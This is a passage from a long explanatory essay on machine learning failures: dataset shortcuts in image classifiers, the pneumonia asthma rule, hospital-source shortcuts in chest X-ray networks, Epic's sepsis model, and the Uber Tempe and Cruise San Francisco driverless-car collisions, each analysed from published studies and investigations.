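This is plausible, but no document shows that Fredkin heard a talk about Kanal and Randall's system. He remembered a network that could be trained, whereas they set most of theirs by statistical methods. Classified reports could also hide a failure as well as a success. Branwen replies that after half a century some report or participant should have confirmed a failure. Kaufman makes a similar point, and adds that listeners enjoy feeling cleverer than the experts, which is a reason to distrust the story. He had also argued that people were calling it a legend within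 ten years of the supposed event, but he withdrew that argument in 2017 after learning of Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper. There is good evidence that nobody has a source for the story, but weaker evidence about how it began.

### Could it happen to a later network?

Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real but thinks the story exaggerates it. He judged this exact failure highly unlikely for the image classifiers of about 2017. Developers usually started from a network that had already learned edges and shapes from over a million varied pictures. They also altered the brightness and colours of training pictures at random. Heat maps could show them which parts of a picture had influenced the answer, so they would notice if a network ignored the tank.

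Branwen also argued that developers commonly standardise brightness before training. Readers in JoshTriplett's thread had a good objection, which was that many systems subtract the average of the whole collection from every picture. If that average is 100, a sunny picture averaging 140 becomes +40 and a cloudy one averaging 60 becomes −40, so the difference remains. It disappears only if the system subtracts each picture's own average. Branwen replied that this second method was still common.

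Branwen cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros as evidence of how much dataset bias matters in practice. A program that had learned to recognise cars from one collection of pictures scored 57% on that collection and 36% on another. He is reassured that the score did not drop close to zero. That is reasonable for sorting holiday photographs, but losing more than a third of the score would be unacceptable in a system that has to detect cars to avoid them.

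The same goes for his argument that dataset bias is self-limiting because it shows up as soon as people use the system, and usually wastes only their time. In a safety-critical task, the first error anyone notices may be an accident. Some shortcuts also keep working long after a system enters use, as the clock did in the subway station.

### Whether such stories mislead

Walton (2024), in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, asks whether science fiction may be an "especially bad" context for thinking critically about machine learning. The essay, published in *SFRA Review*, deals mainly with short stories from the preceding ten years. Most of them are still about whether machines can feel or will rebel, and contain little about training data or statistics. Walton compares the genre to a charming, semi-retired expert who has not kept up with the field and corrects people who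 have.

Fiction can also leave readers' existing misconceptions unchallenged. In Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL" (2023), a language model stores the complete text of everything its makers have given it. Real models generally don't store their training texts this way, but Hewitt can make it true in his invented world, so a reader who already believes it of real models has no reason to reconsider.

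*Starfish* is older than the stories Walton discusses and escapes part of the criticism, because its disaster comes from training examples and rewards rather than a grievance against people. But its wording still suggests that the gel has an inner life. The gel is "satisfied" with an answer and knows "which side it was on". Walton shows that Watts's later story "Malak" does something similar, using words such as "hesitated" for an autonomous weapon while insisting that it feels nothing. A reader of *Starfish* could easily remember the gel as a traitor and forget the role of the files.

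Walton examines stories, not their readers, so the essay can't show how often fiction leaves people with false beliefs. Walton also allows that many of the stories are about something else, such as racism or labour, and that the genre may soon improve. The Hacker News thread offers a little evidence about readers. The commenter who described the subway station had forgotten which book it came from but remembered how a shortcut works. Novels are presented as fiction, but another commenter had learned the tank story from a professor who believed it, and had believed it too until that day.

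Branwen wants people to stop telling the tank story even as a parable, because it doesn't show how common such failures are and makes them seem obvious and rather funny. He worries more about systems that skilfully pursue the wrong goal. *Starfish* is a better warning of that danger, since its gel passes every test its owners think of. Several people in the thread defended the tank story as a memorable way to teach beginners to ask what a network has learned, as long as teachers present it as a parable.

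A true case suggests that the warning alone may not be enough. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher who knew the story, led a project to recognise 54 kinds of insect. Students photographed the specimens in alcohol, one kind at a time, and bubbles in the alcohol looked different from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heat map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. A standard tool had caught the error, as Branwen would expect. Dietterich advised always randomising, even without knowing what might go wrong. Random order would have spread each day's bubbles across many kinds of insect, making them useless for telling the kinds apart.

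## Hospital models that predict pneumonia and sepsis

Medical records are full of clues like the bubbles in Dietterich's photographs, because they record both what was wrong with patients and what the hospital did. MYCIN's builders took their rules from doctors, but later developers trained models on the records. One model learned to treat asthma as a good sign in patients with pneumonia. Another based its predictions from chest X-rays partly on which hospital had taken them. A third, which warns of sepsis, was in use at hundreds of US hospitals when a university team found that it missed two thirds of cases.

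### Asthma as a good sign

In the mid-1990s a US research project looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would be cheaper and more comfortable for them. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die in hospital, including a neural network, a program that learned if-then rules, and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of findings into a probability. The study used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. The eight methods did about equally well. Of the roughly 30% of test patients that each method rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

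*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), from the same project, tested different penalties for calling a patient low-risk who then died. When this penalty equalled the one for the opposite error, the rule-learning program classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but only because it called nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When the penalty was 30 times as large, the low-risk group shrank to 35% of patients and contained 15 deaths. This met the doctors' requirement that about 99% of the group survive, but overall accuracy fell to 45%.

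*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the program produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. No choice of penalties could correct the rule, even a heavier one for deaths, because intensive care had prevented the deaths that would have counted against it.

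Caruana, who had worked on the original project, published this account about two decades later. He and his colleagues trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients and found the pattern again, so the account doesn't depend only on memory. The explanation is harder to check from the patient records, because none of the 46 findings listed for each patient describes treatment.

### Why the rule would have failed in use

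The models estimated

P(death, given the patient's findings and the usual hospital care)

but a doctor who is deciding whether to admit someone needs to know

P(death, given the patient's findings and treatment at home)

For many patients with mild pneumonia, the risk of death may be similar in hospital and at home. For patients with asthma, it is much higher at home. Suppose 1,000 young people with asthma and pneumonia arrive at a group of hospitals. With intensive care 8 of them would die, and at home 80 would. A model trained on records of past patients who received intensive care puts their risk at 0.8%, which is correct only if they receive it too. Because 0.8% is below the doctors' 1% limit for sending patients home, the hospitals send them home and 80 die.

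Testing on held-back patients could not reveal this, because those patients had also received intensive care. Ambrosino and colleagues had warned of the general problem. All their data came from hospital patients, so their method assumed that low-risk patients would do as well at home. They planned to check this assumption with records that included people treated at home.

This would be concept drift caused by the model, which would lead hospitals to stop giving the treatment. Retraining on the new records would eventually correct the rule, but some patients would have to die first, as they would with a version of MYCIN that learned about cholera only from results.

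### Choosing a model that doctors could read

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the 14,199 patients, the networks' advantage was only about 0.02.

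The project chose logistic regression for use with patients anyway. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number. The researchers knew how to correct the networks for asthma too, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. As a hypothetical example, Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women might also receive especially aggressive treatment, which would lead a network to learn to send them home.

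The later model suggests that this caution was justified. It graphs risk separately for each finding and for a few pairs of findings, then sums the results. The graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that it was as accurate as the best of the 1990s networks, so by then doctors no longer had to give up accuracy for a readable model.

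Reading a model's rules helps only if the reader knows enough medicine to notice an error. The asthma rule was easy to question because it contradicted common medical knowledge, but a pattern in an obscure blood test might not stand out. Deleting a finding from the data may not be enough either. The records list wheezing separately, so a model retrained without the asthma entry could use wheezing to identify many of the same patients.

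### X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 42,396 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images and kept the Indiana images for external validation, which means testing a model on data from places not represented in its training data.

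The table shows how this network did on new images. For the last column, the researchers set the threshold to give a sensitivity of at least 95%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model flags.

| Test images | AUC | Images without pneumonia that the network wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 | 29% |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 | 55% |
| NIH alone | 0.733 | 77% |
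| Indiana | 0.815 | 77% |

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 looks like a network that worked at home and failed when it travelled. But when Zech and colleagues tested the two training hospitals separately, it did no better there than in Indiana. The score of 0.931 had overstated how well it could find pneumonia anywhere. (The Indiana figure is also imprecise, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.)

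### How prevalence became a shortcut

The combined score could exceed both separate ones because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Imagine a program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and b the share of the other images that come from NIH. The program ranks a pair correctly with probability ab and ties when both images come from the same hospital, so

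AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b) / 2

A model that scored chest X-rays only by which hospital they came from would get an AUC of about 0.857 on the full collection, because 91.5% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 79.9% of those without it came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues tried such a model on their test images and got 0.861. On either hospital's images alone it would score 0.5, the same as chance.

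A network could use this shortcut only if it could tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

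To check whether the pneumonia networks relied on this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
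| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital where an image was taken was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the networks did better on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. Performance in Indiana appeared to fall, though this is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the tank story because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

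Building a separate model for each hospital would not necessarily help. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on inpatient wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two areas used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

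The score of a network trained only at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images. The score of one trained only at NIH fell from 0.750 on NIH images to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. Neither network did significantly worse on images from Indiana than on those from its own hospital. Labelling may explain part of the difference between hospitals, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

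### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which built a model that calculates a sepsis score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

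In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. Epic, the model's developer, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and sepsis occurred in only 843 of those, about one in eight.

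Much of the gap came from what Epic had trained the model to predict. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to the moment a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Antibiotics were also among its inputs, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Such a prediction can be correct but come too late to help. The Michigan team discarded scores recorded after doctors had intervened and used a definition of sepsis closer to that of US government health agencies.

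### Epic's reply

Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported Epic's objection that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up. The company said the researchers' threshold suited a rapid response team willing to check many patients, and a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. It also said hospitals should tune the model before using it.

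A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%. It would not have changed the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range.

Epic had a better point about the model flagging 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff might have treated them earlier if they had acted on the alerts. However, they would have had to check 6,971 patients to find these 183, or about 38 for each one. That could be worthwhile if a check takes a minute and someone's life depends on it, but people who receive 37 unhelpful alerts for every useful one may stop checking properly.

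Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was correct for its own definition of sepsis, but he thought that definition was not the one that mattered to patients. Both AUCs could therefore be right, and a hospital that read only Epic's figure would have had no way to know that Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently.

Other hospitals got very different results with the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

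The mix of patients can also change within a hospital. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals jumped even though the number of patients fell, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were probably sicker on average. COVID-19 also causes many of the same signs as other serious infections. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, but staff had to deal with them during a crisis.

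### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic began work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so that study can't have prompted the project. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis based on signs of organ failure in a patient with a suspected infection. Hospitals can also adjust it to their own past records.

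Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the updated version of Epic's sepsis model during real use at four US health systems, on 227,091 hospital encounters (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above Epic's own measurements of 0.83 to 0.86. On the same patients, the original version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

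| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts to check for each case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The researchers also repeated the test using only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, any of which can indicate that they suspect sepsis. The AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, so the new version depends much less on doctors having spotted sepsis first.

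These results are good evidence that a sepsis model can work outside the hospitals where it was developed. But all four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well it works straight from the supplier. Each system also needs its own threshold. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching only about 42% of the total.

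False alarms remain common too. Staff would have to check or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Pausing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but would not make each alert more likely to be right. Wong and colleagues (2026) add that reported performance has generally been better for three other sepsis models (COMPOSER, SepsisWatch and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) than for Epic's. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

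Research on X-ray models also continues to give mixed results. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* describes a network whose AUC hardly changed between its first group of patients (0.995) and a second (0.984), though its task was to separate pneumonia from normal X-rays, which is easier than separating pneumonia from other lung diseases. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that the AUC of a model for recognising COVID-19 fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a mostly later period. Passing one test therefore doesn't show that a model will keep working, even at the same institution.

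### What a test at a new hospital can miss

External validation exposed the hospital shortcut in the X-ray networks and the weakness of Epic's first model, but it would probably not have exposed the asthma rule. The pneumonia records already came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, and records from a new hospital that also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care would have shown that they rarely died. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It could do well at every hospital that uses chest tubes and still miss patients in the emergency department who don't have one yet.

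Finding such a fault requires information about how patients fare without the usual treatment. Records of patients treated at home would help, but doctors choose whom to send home, so those patients may differ in ways the records don't show. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would remove that difference, but doctors could not ethically do this with people they believe need intensive care. If the model is readable, someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma can question the rule without waiting for either kind of data.

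A model already in use can also distort the data that researchers use to test it. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt doctors to do both, and the alert may then count as a correct prediction. The researchers found that sepsis rates at the four health systems did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. But the hospitals were all already using the old version's alerts, so the comparison can't show how much alerts of any kind affect the count. The study also did not measure whether fewer patients died.

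## Two driverless-car collisions: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Epic's sepsis model leaves treatment to doctors and nurses, but a driverless car has to recognise what is around it, predict how everything will move and act on the prediction itself, often within a second or two. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off and dragged her. Investigators found no broken sensor in either car, and both were driving in conditions their developers had approved.

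### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March, the car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. The pedestrian, 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), was crossing from the central reservation where there was no crosswalk.

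The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
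| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency begins |

The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. The label supplied a likely goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. A single position can't show movement, so after each new label the software predicted that Herzberg would stand still or follow the lane.

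Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

Even without a label for her, a program that simply kept her past positions could have predicted the collision nearly four seconds ahead. By the NTSB's measurements, she was about 3 metres from the central reservation when the car first detected her. About 1.7 seconds later she was roughly 6 metres from it and entering the left-hand lane, so she was moving at about 1.8 metres a second. That lane was 4.1 metres wide, so at the same pace she would reach the car's lane in about another 2.4 seconds, as she did.

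### Choices that worked on most journeys

Most vehicles follow their lanes, and most unidentified objects beside a road, such as bins and signs, stay where they are. Discarding old positions can also make sense, because if the software has confused two objects, one object's movements are a poor guide to the other's. Most people cross at crosswalks, and the crash records for that stretch of road listed no injured pedestrians in ten years.

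Uber also limited the software's emergency braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 71% of the acceleration due to gravity, and braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision needed more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber introduced the delay because a false alarm might make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. A developer might therefore worry about sudden braking, although these figures don't show that false alarms caused those crashes.

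After that second, the software braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began, too close to stop even without the delay. Full permitted braking from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, but the software could increase its braking only gradually, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. To stop in time within those limits, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact, when the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

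The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors. However, in a trial by Thatcham Research, a British test centre, the standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly.

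### The operator as the last safeguard

Volvo's automatic braking was off and Uber's was limited, so safety depended on the operator. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The one-second delay was partly meant to help the operator, but the car gave no signal when the delay began, and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

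People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and this operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, after a tablet made it easier to record unusual events. Other developers, including Cruise, used two-person crews (Fortune, 2019). Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the videos.

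The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision among the contributing factors. It also thought drug use might have impaired Herzberg's judgment. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

That outcome puts most of the legal blame on the operator, the last safeguard. But a person crossing away from a crosswalk was a foreseeable hazard. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators regularly encountered people crossing this way. Their training included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies, partly to prepare them for jaywalkers, whom Uber's software could not properly represent.

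### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

| Area | At the time of the crash | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian | Labelled her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact in Uber's simulation |
| Planning | Discarded positions when labels changed; could not assign jaywalking as a goal; delayed braking | Keeps all positions; can assign jaywalking as a goal; brakes without the delay, even if only to soften a crash |
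| Company safety practice | One operator; few video checks; no safety division; Volvo's braking off | Two operators; live monitoring of attention; a separate safety department; Volvo's braking on |

In the simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Developers can easily make a program handle a crash they have already studied, so this is weak evidence that the software would handle other hazards. Keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changes is a more general improvement, because the software will always mislabel some objects.

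Uber also resolved the conflict that had led it to disable Volvo's system. It worked out how to run both radars together and which system's braking command should have priority. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

### A pedestrian thrown into the next lane

Cruise's robotaxis carried no operator. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman had started to cross the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her towards the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

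Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the collision's technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two reports and recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favourably as possible, which makes their criticisms of the company easier to believe than their excuses for it.

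Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the robotaxi had accurately tracked both the woman and the Nissan. In Koopman's timeline, however, the robotaxi accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predictions for the two were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for collisions between other road users. It stopped tracking her about a second after the Nissan struck her and identified her only intermittently from then on.

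She entered the robotaxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. If the robotaxi had braked at that moment, it would not have hit her. The software sent its braking command about half a second later, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph. A human driver might not have reacted in time either, but fast reactions are one of the main advantages developers claim for driverless cars.

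### How the fallback caused further injury

The robotaxi stopped less than two seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her roughly 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

Pulling over was a fallback meant to reach what developers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the safest possible action. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, because a vehicle that stays in a traffic lane can cause a second collision or block an ambulance. Stranded Cruise robotaxis had already drawn heavy criticism in San Francisco for blocking ambulances, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design.

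According to Carrier Management (2024), the car moved because its software misidentified the woman's location, the point of impact and the car's own position. The software classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so pulling over would have achieved little.

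The fallback depended on the same perception that had just failed. The software classified the impact using its tracking from the moments before, when the woman was so close that the car's body largely hid her from the lidar. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never labelled or tracked them. It had braked before the impact because an unidentified object ahead might be a person, but the car still moved off afterwards.

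Let p be the chance that someone is under the car, D the harm from driving on in that case, and S the expected harm from staying put. Driving on is better only if

p × D < S

If, to use invented numbers, staying put has an expected harm of 1 and dragging a person has a harm of 1,000, the car should move only if the chance of a person underneath is below one in a thousand. Few collisions with a possible pedestrian could meet that standard. Staying put would also have done little harm here, because a remote assistant could soon have looked at the cameras.

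Cruise's assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the woman. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. Koopman believes they knew of the dragging almost at once, and notes from Cruise's interviews support him. One assistant described seeing her thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Whatever they saw, Cruise's design let the car move before anyone could intervene. Uber's operator, by contrast, was in the car from the start but wasn't watching the road.

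The car might have continued for up to 30 metres, but it stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg at a different speed from the others. The Autopian quotes the investigators' explanation that a diagnostic program classified this as a failed wheel-speed sensor. The software therefore stopped the car without recognising that a person was under it. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

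### An "edge case" in every car

Cruise's chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event" and kept the fleet running. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. One event is too few to estimate a rate well. If such injuries occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one per 200 million miles to about one per 0.9 million miles.

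Few of those miles could have tested the fallback with a person under the car, so the record also gives little information about it. Other accidents could leave someone on the ground in front of a robotaxi, even if the exact sequence with the Nissan never happens again. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, quotes a notice in which Cruise said the problem could follow a collision with "a pedestrian positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the software and estimates that all of them had the defect, just as the ships whose computers Cornelius had trained all shared one weakness.

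The recall dealt with a planning fault, the decision to pull over when the car should have stayed still. The car also lost track of the woman and misclassified the impact, which were perception failures. A rule that keeps the car stationary makes those errors less dangerous but doesn't prevent them. Autonomous Vehicle International reprints Cruise's announcement that it had installed the new software in its supervised test fleet.

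Cruise's handling of the crash made the consequences worse. The company had a written plan for responding to serious accidents, but at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". A bystander called the emergency services, but there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Managers concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. By the next morning, more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew that the car had dragged the woman.

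Cruise showed or tried to show officials a full video that day, but in three meetings poor internet connections probably kept them from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging in the initial meetings with regulators, and the company's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* records that Cruise paused its driverless fleet across the country two days later. Until then, the cars had kept operating with the same fallback.

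Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that staff had meant to mislead them. The second finding now looks generous, because in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise's chief executive resigned within weeks of the suspension, and the company then cut 24% of its workforce. It returned to public roads in 2024 with safety drivers. That December, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and redirected the work to driver assistance for private cars. Waymo, Cruise's main American rival, was expanding to more cities at the time.

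## Waymo's robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

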